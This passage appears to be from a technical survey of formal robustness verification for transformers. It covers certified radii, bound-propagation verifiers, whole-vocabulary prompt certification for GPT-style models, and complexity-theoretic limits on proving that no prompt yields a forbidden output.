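Most experiments with these methods follow the test that Shi and colleagues used on their sentiment classifiers, which label a sentence as positive or negative. The test lets one word's embedding move while the others stay fixed, and uses binary search to find the certified radius, the largest distance at which the verifier can prove that the label stays the same.

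A verifier that certifies a larger radius on the same model and sentence has tighter bounds. But the radius is a guarantee about only one sentence, one word position and one choice between two labels, and it doesn't cover text that a model generates token by token. A certificate for every ten-token prompt has to let all ten embeddings vary together, and current methods work poorly when far fewer vary. Huang and colleagues left out tests in which more than three words varied because the radii would have become too small to compare methods.

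### Early verifiers and an exact search

Shi and colleagues found that their certified radii reflected how much each word mattered to the sentiment, which suggests that the bounds are informative about the model. A year later, Bonaert and colleagues also applied their zonotope verifier to sentiment classifiers. According to Huang and colleagues, it is notably more efficient than Shi's backward method but doesn't give better certificates.

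Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, looked for the exact radius instead. Their method finds the nearest input that changes the model's answer, or proves that there is none within a set distance. To make this possible they replaced softmax with sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

$$w_i=\max(u_i-\tau,\,0), \qquad \sum_i w_i=1 .$$

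Scores of 1 and 0.4 give $\tau=0.2$ and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, while scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 1 and 0. Sparsemax is linear once it is known which weights are above zero, so an optimisation program can describe it exactly using yes-or-no variables. A solver searches over combinations of values for these variables and discards whole groups that cannot contain the answer.

Their transformer warns when a car is about to leave its lane. It takes 14 measurements, such as speed and distance from the lane's centre, at each of ten moments. It has one layer, two attention heads and, going by its dimensions, fewer than 1,000 trained weights. Its layer normalisation omits the division, as in Shi's main experiments, and only the measurements at the last moment could vary. The program still had about 2,500 yes-or-no variables, most of them used to sort the attention scores to find $\tau$. Each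 head has ten scores to sort at each of ten positions. Each sort takes a $10\times10$ grid of variables, and ten more mark which attention weights are above zero, for a total of 2,200 across the two heads.

On five test inputs, the plain solver averaged 2,367 seconds and 9.3 million search branches. Liao and colleagues cut these averages to 223 seconds and half a million branches by adding interval bounds for sparsemax and searching outward from the original input in rings. In a larger test, some inputs still took more than an hour.

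They used the method to compare the transformer with a network of similar size without attention. The transformer was more accurate, at 98.3% against 97.5%, but of 60 inputs it was more robust on 26 and less robust on 32. They then trained five networks of each kind and tested each on 20 inputs. The networks without attention kept their answer everywhere within a radius of 0.01 in all 100 tests, and the transformers did so in 69. An over-approximating verifier could not have settled the comparison, because a smaller certified radius for the transformers might only mean that its approximation of attention is loose.

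### Tuning the planes for products

Huang and colleagues tested the blended planes that they use to bound products on sentiment classifiers with up to three layers, four heads and a width of 256. They trained the classifiers on Yelp reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film reviews. These are the average certified radii in Euclidean distance, with Shi's fixed planes as the baseline.

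| Dataset and layers | Fixed planes | Tuned blends | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.3065 | 0.3232 | 5% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 0.2109 | 0.2213 | 5% |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.1300 | 0.1415 | 9% |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.4657 | 0.4680 | 0.5% |
| SST, 2 layers | 0.3291 | 0.3362 | 2% |
| SST, 3 layers | 0.2706 | 0.2786 | 3% |

The gains are small but mostly consistent. Across all models and norms, one of their two methods (blended planes, or planes tangent to a curved bound) certified the largest radius in about 85% of cases. Their introduction describes this as verifying 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot verify, a much stronger claim than the results support. The blends include Shi's fixed planes as a special case, so in theory they can never do worse, but gradient descent sometimes stops at a poor setting. On the one-layer SST model, Shi's planes often certified a larger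 radius. With three layers, checking a single radius took up to 100 seconds, compared with up to 21 for the baseline, and each binary search needed about 15 checks.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* introduces a verifier called BuFFeT, which arrives at the same blends by another route. Let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be the two upper planes for a product. The lower of the two is the better bound at every point, but $\min(U_1,U_2)$ is a bent surface, and carrying both planes through every later operation would make their number grow exponentially. BuFFeT rewrites the minimum with a ReLU and then replaces the ReLU by a line $\alpha x$ that never lies above it:

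$$\min(U_1,U_2)=U_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(U_1-U_2)\ \le\ (1-\alpha)\,U_1+\alpha\,U_2, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

BuFFeT can borrow ways of choosing $\alpha$ from research on such lines for ordinary ReLU networks. One version uses Shi and colleagues' rule for ReLU, which depends on whether the upper or the lower limit of $U_1-U_2$ is larger in absolute value. But if the factors have ranges of width $w_q$ and $w_k$, the formulas put the limits at exactly $\pm w_qw_k$, so their absolute values are always tied. The gains reported for this version probably come from how the software breaks ties, or from tighter limits than the formulas give.

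The other version tunes every $\alpha$ by gradient descent. Its developers tested it on ten classifiers, the largest with six layers and a width of 512, and ran 140 verification tasks on each. With one layer, it certified about the same $\ell_1$ radii as Shi's mixed forward and backward method. With six layers, its radii were up to 3.6 times larger. On TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model trained as a sentiment classifier, they were up to 2.7 times larger. These results and the 9% in the table above do not show which verifier is more precise, because these are best cases, the 9% is an average, and the models and baselines differ.

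Tuning made BuFFeT between 33 and 97 times slower than the baseline. On the six-layer SST model, BuFFeT took an average of 974 seconds to find a radius, while the baseline took 11. Some of this extra time may be avoidable, because BuFFeT starts from random values of $\alpha$. In one run that its developers plotted, it needed about 600 steps just to match the baseline's bound on the margin. Huang and colleagues instead start close to Shi's planes.

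### One attention head of GPT-2

None of these classifiers generates text. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, bounded one attention head at a time in GPT-2 small, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. A head is one of the weighted averages that an attention layer computes in parallel. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 blocks.

The idea is to bound the attention weights and the values together. Suppose a head reads two tokens. The first has score 0 and value 0, and the second has score $x$ and value $1-x$, with $x$ in $[-0.1,0.1]$. The output is

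$$\frac{e^x}{1+e^x}\,(1-x),$$

which is 0.5 at $x=0$ and reaches at most 0.523, at $x=-0.1$. A verifier that bounds the two factors separately allows a weight of 0.525 and a value of 1.1, so it arrives at 0.577. It overestimates the possible increase by a factor of about three. Shrinking the range of $x$ tenfold does not help, because the true increase shrinks just as fast as the error.

Ataei puts the changes in all the token vectors and all the attention weights into one long vector $\xi$, and gives every product of two entries its own variable in a matrix $Y$. For a real input $Y=\xi\xi^\top$. An optimiser cannot handle that equation efficiently, so Ataei requires only that the matrix

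$$\begin{pmatrix}1&\xi^\top\\ \xi&Y\end{pmatrix}$$

have no negative eigenvalues, which is true of every real input. The head's output along a chosen direction is then linear in these variables. The exponential in softmax enters through a type of constraint that represents it exactly from below, and a chord bounds it from above. On a two-token problem like the one above, this method returns the true maximum to within the solver's precision. In general it is still an over-approximation, but Ataei proves that its error shrinks with the square of the radius.

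The experiments used five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens and bounded each head's output at an early position, where the head reads 5, 9 or 13 tokens. Each token vector the head reads could move by a set fraction of its length. The next table gives the median error of each bound on the 5-token problems, as a multiple of the distance the head's output can move. CROWN is the backward linear method that Shi and colleagues built on, and α-CROWN also tunes the slopes of its lines.

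| Radius, as a share of vector length | Intervals | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ataei's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| 0.2% | 9.1 | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.019 |
| 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

Ataei's bound was the tightest in all 5,760 comparisons, half of them with the reading position fixed. It took a median of 22 seconds to compute when every token could vary, while CROWN took about 0.02 seconds.

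When the token at the reading position stays fixed, the exact maximum is within reach, so one can measure the error against the truth. Write $s_j$ for the score of token $j$ and $h_j$ for its value along the chosen direction. The output is $\sum_j e^{s_j}h_j\,/\sum_j e^{s_j}$, and it exceeds a number $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda)>0 .$$

Each term depends on only one token, so one can maximise the terms separately and then search for the largest $\lambda$ that the output can reach. Compared with these exact answers, Ataei's bound had a median error of 0.4% of the output's range at a radius of 0.2%, and 4.8% at a radius of 2%.

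Verifiers must also account for rounding. In 230 of 60,154 problems in a preliminary run on small artificial heads, the solver's answer was lower than a value that some input attains, so relying on it would have produced false certificates. Ataei therefore recomputes a bound that holds even if the solver's answer is only approximate, and adds an allowance for rounding.

The certificates are still far from certifying GPT-2's next token. Each one bounds a single head's output, along the direction in which that output normally points, for small changes to the vectors the head reads. The bounds are accurate only for changes below about 0.4% of a vector's length, and swapping one word for another would normally change the vector far more. For changes of up to 1%, the certified upper limit on a single attention weight is 14 times the lower limit in the median case.

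### The size of the verified models

The table lists the largest model in each of the last four experiments. These models' weight counts are calculated from the stated dimensions and exclude word embeddings. For comparison, the table also includes Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model whose weights Meta published in 2024. The developers of the strongest closed models do not publish their weight counts.

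| Model | Layers | Width | Weights | Time for one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-departure classifier, exact search | 1 | 14 | under 1,000 | 223 s on average |
| Sentiment classifier, tuned blends | 3 | 256 | 1.6 million | up to 100 s per radius |
| Sentiment classifier, BuFFeT | 6 | 512 | 9.4 million | 974 s on average |
| One head of GPT-2 small | part of 1 | 768 | 0.2 million | 382 s for 13 tokens (median) |
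| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | about 400 billion | not attempted |

Llama 3.1 405B has 21 times as many layers as the deepest classifier in the table, is 32 times as wide and has about 43,000 times as many weights. BuFFeT's six-layer models and the lane-departure model also use the simplified layer normalisation, which language models generally do not use. Huang and colleagues did not try larger pre-trained models, citing the limits of current verification techniques and of their GPUs.

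### Depth, memory and branching

Three obstacles keep the verified models small. The first is that bounds loosen with depth. For Huang's Yelp classifiers, the best certified radius fell from 0.32 with one layer to 0.14 with three. Some of this fall could be because the deeper models are less robust. Nobody has computed the exact radii of these models, so the effect of looser bounds can't be separated from a real loss of robustness.

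Ataei traces much of the looseness to bounding one operation at a time. For example, when a vector of $d$ numbers can move by a total distance $\rho$ from a point where all entries are equal, its variance inside layer normalisation is at most $\rho^2/d$, because the distance is split among the entries. A verifier that bounds each square separately treats every entry as if it could move nearly the whole distance at once, and gets $(d-1)\rho^2/d$. In GPT-2 small this is 767 times too high. Ataei proves that for a single layer of operations no choice of slopes avoids this kind of loss. In the single-head tests, up to 500 rounds of further tuning barely changed α-CROWN's results.

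The same effect is large in whole blocks. Ataei moved one token vector at the input of a GPT-2 block and looked at the curved part of the block's effect on a head in the next block, which is what remains after subtracting the best linear approximation at the starting point. The theory predicts that a method like CROWN overestimates this part by a median factor of 140. At radii of up to 0.1%, CROWN's actual bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times looser than predicted. A verifier that certifies a text output has to propagate such errors through every block.

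Memory is the second obstacle. Linear bounds between two layers need a $d\times d$ matrix for every pair of positions where the first can influence the second. In single precision, one such matrix takes about 1 MB for BuFFeT's largest model and 1.07 GB for Llama 3.1 405B. A ten-token prompt has 55 such pairs, so the upper bounds alone would fill 59 GB. The saving from Shi's forward method disappears when every token can vary.

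Zonotopes need memory mainly for the coefficients of their noise symbols. For a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 small, the MLPs can add up to 368,640 symbols, and storing their coefficients for just the 7,680 outputs of the last block would take 11 GB. The products in the attention layers add more symbols.

Ataei's method uses a matrix that gains 193 rows and 193 columns for every token the head reads. Solving one head took a median of 22 seconds with 5 tokens, 115 seconds with 9 and 382 seconds with 13, so the time grew roughly with the cube of the number of rows. If this trend continued, a single head reading 100 tokens would take about two days. Ataei also describes a version whose size grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, but has not measured how much accuracy it loses.

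The third obstacle is the amount of computation branching takes. A verifier whose bound is too loose can split the set of inputs into parts and bound each part separately. Ataei did this by cutting the range of an attention score in half. With 24 solver runs per head, at a radius of 1% on one prompt, the median gap between the bound and the best value found fell from 8.7% to 2.0% of the output's range. The tighter bound took 24 times as much computation and covers only one head.

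The number of possible splits in a deep model grows with every head and position. With the encoding of Liao and colleagues, a sparsemax version of GPT-2 small would need about 63,000 yes-or-no variables for a ten-token prompt, not counting those for its MLPs. Each additional variable can double the solver's work in the worst case. The solver already takes minutes on the lane-departure model, which has 2,500 variables.

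## From a region around one input to every short prompt

All the experiments above started from a particular input. A certificate that covers every ten-token prompt has no such starting point, so the verifier has to build its region from the vocabulary.

### Boxes and hulls around a set of tokens

Let $S_i$ be the set of tokens allowed at position $i$, and $e(t)$ the embedding of token $t$. The simplest region is the smallest box that contains all the allowed embeddings. In each coordinate $c$ it runs from

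$$\ell_{i,c}=\min_{t\in S_i} e(t)_c \qquad\text{to}\qquad u_{i,c}=\max_{t\in S_i} e(t)_c .$$

The convex hull is a tighter region. It contains every weighted average of the allowed embeddings:

$$H_i=\Big\{\sum_{t\in S_i}p_t\,e(t)\;:\;p_t\ge0,\ \sum_{t}p_t=1\Big\}.$$

The region for a whole prompt contains every combination of points, one from each position's box or hull. Each region has a fixed number of positions, so certifying prompts of one to ten tokens takes ten runs of the verifier, one for each length.

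For example, if two tokens have embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the hull is the line segment between them, where the coordinates always add up to 1. The box is the unit square, which also contains $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so the sum ranges from 0 to 2.

The box gets looser relative to the hull as the number of dimensions grows. As a rough stand-in for GPT-2 small, take 50,000 embeddings with 768 coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In any fixed direction, the hull extends as far as the farthest token, about 4.2. In the direction that weights all coordinates equally, the box extends $\sqrt{768}\approx28$ times as far, to about 116.

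To bound a linear function over the convex hull of the tokens, a verifier only has to evaluate the function on every token and take the largest value, because a linear function on a hull is largest at a corner and every corner is a token. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, write that computing a convex hull precisely is infeasible in high dimensions, which is why verifiers of text classifiers use boxes. That is right if one wants a description of the hull's faces, but this bound doesn't require one.

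A verifier can also draw the box later. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) note in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that it must draw the box before the model combines words, but can do so after any step that processes each word separately. In a GPT-style model, the first layer normalisation is such a step. The verifier can run it exactly on all 50,000 tokens at each position, then compute their exact queries, keys and values, so it never has to divide by a standard deviation close to zero. After the first attention layer, each vector depends on several tokens, so this shortcut no longer works.

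### Certificates for synonyms and typos

Jia and colleagues used their boxes on classifiers that label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. An attacker could replace each word in a review with one of up to eight similar words. Jia and colleagues chose these from a 50,000-word vocabulary and dropped any that were too unlikely in context according to a language model. The median review had $10^{31}$ variants, and the maximum was $10^{271}$. The researchers used interval arithmetic to propagate the boxes through the network.

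Jia and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test reviews on which the network is provably right for every variant. A convolutional network, which slides small filters along the text, had a certified accuracy of 0.1% after ordinary training. Training it to make the interval bounds tight raised this to 74.2%, but lowered accuracy on the original reviews from 89% to 81%. The same network was still right on 75.0% of reviews when a genetic algorithm searched for damaging variants, so the share on which it is actually right for every variant lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. Part of the gain came from a trainable layer that moved the word vectors so that boxes fitted them better. Without it, they could not get a convolutional network's certified accuracy above 52.2%.

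Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, capped the number of changes instead, at $\delta$ synonyms or keyboard typos per sentence. A box suits this badly, since it also contains the sentence in which every word has changed. They take the vector $x_0$ of the original sentence and the vectors $p^{(1)},\dots,p^{(M)}$ of all versions with a single change, and form the hull of $x_0$ and the points

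$$x_0+\delta\,(p^{(m)}-x_0).$$

A sentence with exactly $\delta$ changes is the average of $\delta$ of these points, so the hull contains it.

Many of the sets of variants were small enough to check in full, which gave exact figures. With up to three typos per sentence, a shallow network trained against a standard attack was right on 74.9% of test sentences under that attack, but on only 25.8% when every variant was checked. The attack had therefore missed typos that caused an error in about half of the test sentences. A network trained for tight interval bounds scored 73.1% on both tests and 74.2% without typos. For networks without that training, the interval bounds were very loose even though the networks were shallow.

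| Allowed texts | Number of texts |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 synonyms in a film-review sentence (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues) | at most 5,136 |
| Up to 3 typos in a film-review sentence (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues) | at most 1,436,026 |
| Up to 8 substitutes for every word of a review (Jia and colleagues) | $10^{31}$ in the median, up to $10^{271}$ |
| Every ten-token prompt, 50,000 tokens | $10^{47}$ |

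Going by the last two rows, certifying prompts is harder because the region at each position is wider, not because there are more texts. Jia's method handled sets far larger than the set of all ten-token prompts. But its box encloses at most nine words of similar meaning at each position, and a prompt certificate has to enclose the entire vocabulary. A sentiment classifier can also learn to ignore the difference between a word and its synonym, whereas a language model that ignored the difference between one prompt and another would be useless.

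Neither group worked on a large transformer. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, obtained synonym certificates at the scale of BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018. Their guarantee applies to an ensemble that combines BERT's answers on many randomly altered copies of the text, not to BERT on its own.

### Insertions, deletions and a decoder rewritten as a recurrent network

Deleting a word, unlike replacing it with a synonym, moves every later word one place forward, so boxes defined position by position no longer line up with the words. This matters when the allowed texts are edits of a given text, such as all the ways to pad or trim a known attack. It causes no trouble when each position already ranges over the whole vocabulary, because the shortened text falls into the region for the shorter length.

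Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, solved the problem for LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time and carry a fixed-size state from each word to the next. Their method, ARC, takes a text and a list of permitted edits, for example deleting "to" or "the" once and replacing "movie" with "film" once. For every pair $(i,j)$ and every combination of edits used so far, it keeps one box around all the states the network can be in after reading $i$ words of an edited text that come from the first $j$ words of the original. ARC computes each box from earlier boxes, so texts with the same beginning share the work, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Merging states into one box loses precision. For example, if one edited text leads to a state in $[1,2]$ and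 another to a state in $[10,12]$, the merged interval is $[1,12]$.

A transformer has no such running state, because each position attends to all earlier ones. One could store boxes for all the earlier keys and values, but this takes more memory and doesn't track how many words have been substituted. Suppose the text is "A B", the synonyms are "a" and "b", and only one substitution is allowed. The box for the first key encloses the keys for "A" and "a", and the box for the second encloses the keys for "B" and "b", so together they allow "a b", which has two substitutions.

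Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, get around this by rewriting attention as a recurrence. Take the query at the last position $n$, and let $s_i$ be its score with the key at position $i$ and $v_i$ the value vector there. Start from $g_1=s_1$ and $f_1=v_1$ and compute

$$g_i=\log\!\big(e^{g_{i-1}}+e^{s_i}\big), \qquad f_i=\sigma(g_{i-1}-s_i)\,f_{i-1}+\sigma(s_i-g_{i-1})\,v_i , \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac1{1+e^{-x}} .$$

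Here $g_i$ is the logarithm of the total unnormalised weight of the first $i$ tokens, and $f_i$ is the weighted average of their values, so $f_n$ is exactly the attention output. If three tokens all have score 0, the second gets weight $\tfrac12$ and $g_2=\log2$. The third then gets weight $\tfrac13$, so $f_3$ is the plain average of the three values. The recurrences for $g$ and $f$ are the two recurrent layers of the title.

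The resulting verifier, ARC-Tran, keeps ARC's boxes around the pair $(f_i,g_i)$. It also adds the vector that encodes a word's position only after the word's final position is determined. When "to" is deleted from "to the", for example, "the" needs the vector for position one.

Zhang and colleagues tested a transformer with one layer and two attention heads on short film-review sentences. They allowed up to two words to be duplicated and up to two to be replaced by synonyms, so the texts could get longer but not shorter. They left out layer normalisation.

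| Training method | Accuracy | Right on every variant, by enumeration | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.9% | 63.3% | 9.1% |
| With random variants | 80.5% | 67.3% | 9.0% |
| With variants from an attack | 79.8% | 71.2% | 14.2% |
| For tight ARC-Tran bounds | 79.2% | 72.7% | 64.8% |

In the third row, the verifier fails to certify 57 of the 71 percentage points it could have. As with Jia's networks, the bounds become useful only when the model is trained for them, which is little help to someone who wants a certificate for an existing model.

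Intervals probably cause some of the shortfall. ARC-Tran computes a range for $f_i$ from each of two formulas, $f_{i-1}$ plus a multiple of $v_i-f_{i-1}$ and $v_i$ plus a multiple of $f_{i-1}-v_i$, and keeps the overlap. If all values lie in $[0,1]$ and the verifier has no bounds on the scores, the overlap after ten tokens is $[-9,10]$, although an average of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot leave that range. Zhang and colleagues note that the weights on $f_{i-1}$ and $v_i$ always add up to one, and suggest using zonotopes to take advantage of this.

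The construction is limited to one layer. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why, but the formulas suggest a reason. The recurrence processes the text for one fixed query, that of the last position, which is enough when a single layer feeds the classifier. A second layer also reads the first layer's output at every earlier position, and each of those outputs has its own query, which the model compares with all the keys before it. A state of fixed size cannot hold that information, so the verifier must again store boxes for every earlier key and value.

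A similar calculation shows how much easier one layer is. Suppose the prompt comes first and a fixed text follows it. In the first layer the query at the last position is then a known vector, and the score $s_i(t)$ and value $h_i(t)$ of a prompt token $t$ along a chosen direction depend only on $t$ and its position $i$. Ataei's exact test for a single head applies without any box. Some prompt of $k$ tokens pushes the head's output above $\lambda$ exactly when

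$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{t}\;e^{s_i(t)}\big(h_i(t)-\lambda\big)\;+\;\sum_{j\in\text{fixed text}}e^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda)\;>\;0 .$$

For ten tokens, this takes 500,000 evaluations for each $\lambda$ and covers all $10^{47}$ prompts. The method fails in the second layer because the score at position 5 depends on the first five tokens together, so we can no longer maximise the terms separately.

### The relaxation gap

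Let $R$ be the region around the prompts, and let $M_R$ be the largest margin that any sequence of vectors in $R$ achieves. Since $R$ contains every prompt,

$$M_k\;\le\;M_R\;\le\;\text{the verifier's upper bound}.$$

A better verifier can lower its bound towards $M_R$ but not below it. If $M_R$ is positive, some sequence of vectors in the region produces the target, so a perfect verifier would fail on that region even if no sequence of tokens produces the target. This is an inference from the definitions, not a measured result, and it doesn't show how often such failures occur in trained language models.

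Suppose the prompt is one token long and the vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings $-1$ and $1$. Let the target's margin at embedding $x$ be $0.5-x^2$. Both tokens give a margin of $-0.5$, so the target is unreachable. The convex hull of the embeddings is the interval $[-1,1]$, and the margin at its midpoint is $+0.5$.

There is much more room for this to happen with long prompts in real models. Choosing ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 156 bits, while the corresponding points in the hulls can vary in 7,680 continuous coordinates in GPT-2 small.

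Published experiments with soft prompts don't settle whether the hull can be certified, because the vectors that Meyer and colleagues allow, and the ones Jiang and Haghtalab constructed for GPT-2, may lie far outside it. A soft prompt rules out a certificate on the hull only if each of its vectors is a weighted average of token embeddings. One could search for such a prompt directly by adjusting the weights $p_t$ at each position with gradient ascent on the margin. If the search succeeds, no verifier can certify the region as it stands, but if it fails, the question stays open.

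Casadio and colleagues describe a related problem in text classification, which they call the embedding gap. Usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. A smaller region around a sentence is easier to verify but contains fewer other sentences, so the proof covers little new text. A region built from the whole vocabulary contains every prompt, so a successful proof would cover all of them. The only harm from the surplus vectors is that they can make the proof fail.

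### Longer prompts

The softmax limits from the discussion of bound propagation also show what happens when a prompt has 1,000 tokens instead of ten. If the scores at a position can differ by at most $r$, a single attention weight can be as large as

$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-r}} .$$

The table gives this limit and the total of all $n$ limits, which a verifier that bounds each weight separately would allow.

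| Range of the scores $r$ | Largest weight, $n=10$ | Total, $n=10$ | Largest weight, $n=1{,}000$ | Total, $n=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.232 | 2.3 | 0.0027 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 9.4 | 0.129 | 129 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 10 | 0.957 | 957 |

Attention weights always sum to 1, but the verifier's upper bounds on them can sum to more. If each score is known to within a range of width $r$, these bounds sum to at most $e^r$, so length does little harm when $r$ is small. When $r$ is large, each of the 1,000 tokens might receive nearly all of the attention, and the verifier must allow for all of them doing so at once. If the values lie in $[-1,1]$, it would then bound the output by 957 instead of 1.

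A fallback bound relies on the fact that an attention head's output is a weighted average of the value vectors, so it stays inside their convex hull whatever the attention scores or prompt length. If every position can hold any token in the vocabulary, the first layer's hull is the same for 1,000 tokens as for ten, apart from the information about position. The bound stops growing with length, but it ignores the scores, so the verifier must allow for the possibility that any prompt directs a head's full attention to any token in the vocabulary.

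Longer prompts can have more control over the output, so loose bounds explain only part of the effect of length. Suppose a fixed text of 100 tokens follows the prompt and all attention scores lie within 1 of each other. Ten prompt tokens can then receive at most 21% of the attention at the last position, because $10/(10+100/e)\approx0.21$, while 1,000 prompt tokens can receive up to 96%.

There are few measurements of how length affects certification. *STR-Cert* (2024) certifies models that read text in photographs against an attacker who changes the pixels. For the two models with LSTM layers, the share of certified images dropped sharply once the predicted text was longer than nine characters. Certification worked poorly for the one with two such layers from eleven characters on. Each step of an LSTM multiplies two uncertain numbers, and the errors pass on to the next step. These lengths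 are for the model's output, so the result applies more directly to long targets than to long prompts.

### Splitting the vocabulary

A verifier that fails on the whole vocabulary can divide it into groups and draw a separate region around each. With $m$ groups per position, every prompt of $k$ tokens belongs to one of $m^k$ combinations, and a negative bound for each combination certifies every prompt. If each group contains a single token, the relaxation gap disappears and the method amounts to running every prompt.

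| Groups per position | Cases for 3 tokens | Cases for 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,000 | $10^{10}$ |
| 100 | $10^6$ | $10^{20}$ |
| 50,000 | $1.25\times10^{14}$ | $10^{47}$ |

At one second per case, checking all three-token prompts takes 12 days with 100 groups, and checking all ten-token prompts takes 317 years with only 10 groups. Many of the verifiers described above took more than a second to solve a single problem on a far smaller model.

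The verifier can use different token groups in different cases. It can start with the whole vocabulary at every position, pick one position, split its tokens into two halves and bound the margin in both cases. It drops each case whose bound is negative and splits the others again. When no cases remain, the verifier has certified every prompt. Ataei applied this branching to attention scores. If a case shrinks to a single prompt and its margin is positive, the verifier has found a counterexample.

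The prompt length this method can handle depends on how small the token groups must be for the bounds to succeed. A budget of a billion cases allows about 30 halvings on each path, since $2^{30}\approx10^9$. For three-token prompts, that is ten halvings per position, which leaves groups of about 50 tokens. For ten-token prompts, it is three per position, which leaves groups of about 6,250 tokens. Halving one position at a time would help more if some positions barely affected the margin, because the verifier could leave those unsplit.

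Groups of 6,250 tokens may not be much easier to certify than the whole vocabulary. In the random model of embeddings used earlier, the box around all 50,000 tokens extends to about 4.2 in each coordinate, and a box around 6,250 tokens picked at random extends to about 3.7. Sorting the tokens into groups by three chosen coordinates narrows the box in those three and hardly changes it in the other 765. Trained embeddings form clusters, so real groups could be tighter, by an amount that would vary between models.

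Similarity of meaning is also a poor way to choose the groups. Jia and colleagues considered giving one shared vector to all words connected by a chain of neighbours, so that the network could not tell them apart. Of their 50,000 words, 19,122 were in a single class, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Another 24,389 had no neighbours.

### Whole-vocabulary certificates so far

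Jia and colleagues certified a network while allowing any word in the vocabulary at several positions. The network read a sequence of 3 to 10 words and decided whether the first word was the same as the last. The certificate covered every possible choice of the words in between, of which there were up to eight. After training for tight interval bounds, an LSTM with a 300-dimensional state reached a certified accuracy of 100% on 1,000 test sequences. This is encouraging for a recurrent network, because its long chains of computation tend to amplify any looseness in the bounds. But the correct answer never depends on the middle words, so training could teach the network to ignore them.

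No published certificate appears to cover all prompts of three or more tokens for a trained language model with several layers. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found none, but this is weak evidence because one search can easily miss work that uses other terms. The nearest match, *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), constructs one fixed transformer that samples its output from the most probable tokens and proves a hardness result about it. Deciding whether any prompt in a bounded set makes this transformer emit a given string with probability above one half is complete for $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$, a class that contains NP.

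## What complexity theory proves about certification

The verifiers described so far run out of precision or time on models far smaller than those that companies deploy. Better methods may narrow the gap, but only within limits set by complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory any algorithm needs to solve a problem. These limits also apply to methods not yet invented.

A verifier that can only run the model, without reading its weights, has to try every prompt, because even the last untried prompt may produce a forbidden output. Feng and Stiller state this as a theorem in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*. In the results below, the verifier has the complete description of the model.

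### How theorists grade difficulty

Complexity theorists classify yes-or-no questions by how fast the computation needed to answer them grows with the length of the input. One such question is whether some prompt of at most $n$ tokens makes a given model output $y$.

- A question is in P if an algorithm always answers it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.
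- It is in NP if every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, as a completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution.
- It is in co-NP if every "no" has such a proof.
- NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the proofs may be exponentially long and checking them may take exponential time.
- EXPSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with an exponential amount of memory, however long it takes.
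- A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly on every input, even with unlimited time and memory.

A question is hard for a class if every question in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that NP-complete questions have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it. NEXPTIME-complete and EXPSPACE-complete questions provably have no such algorithm.

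### Prompts of any length

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study the problem of deciding whether a transformer accepts any text. Their models are encoders, which read a text and return a number instead of writing more text. An encoder accepts a text if it returns 1. Certification becomes a case of this problem if one builds an encoder that returns 1 exactly when a prompt would produce the forbidden output. If that encoder accepts no text, no prompt produces the output.

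The question is provably undecidable for encoders with the following three features. The embedding at position $i$ contains both $i$ and the running total $0+1+\dots+i$. A small ReLU network processes each attention score. Hardmax replaces softmax, so the positions with the highest score share the attention equally and the rest get none.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle with a finite set of tile types, rules about which types may be neighbours, and a required first and last tile. The player must fill a staircase whose rows have one tile, two tiles, three tiles and so on, and may stop after any number of rows. No algorithm can decide, for every set of rules, whether the player can finish. Written out row by row, a staircase is a text with one token per tile, so ten tokens make four rows. The running totals let the encoder work out each token's row and column. Three attention heads then look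 up the previous tile, the next tile, and the tile in the same column of the next row. With four layers the encoder can check every rule, so it accepts exactly the finished staircases. An algorithm that could decide whether the encoder accepts any text would also decide whether the puzzle can be finished, which is impossible.

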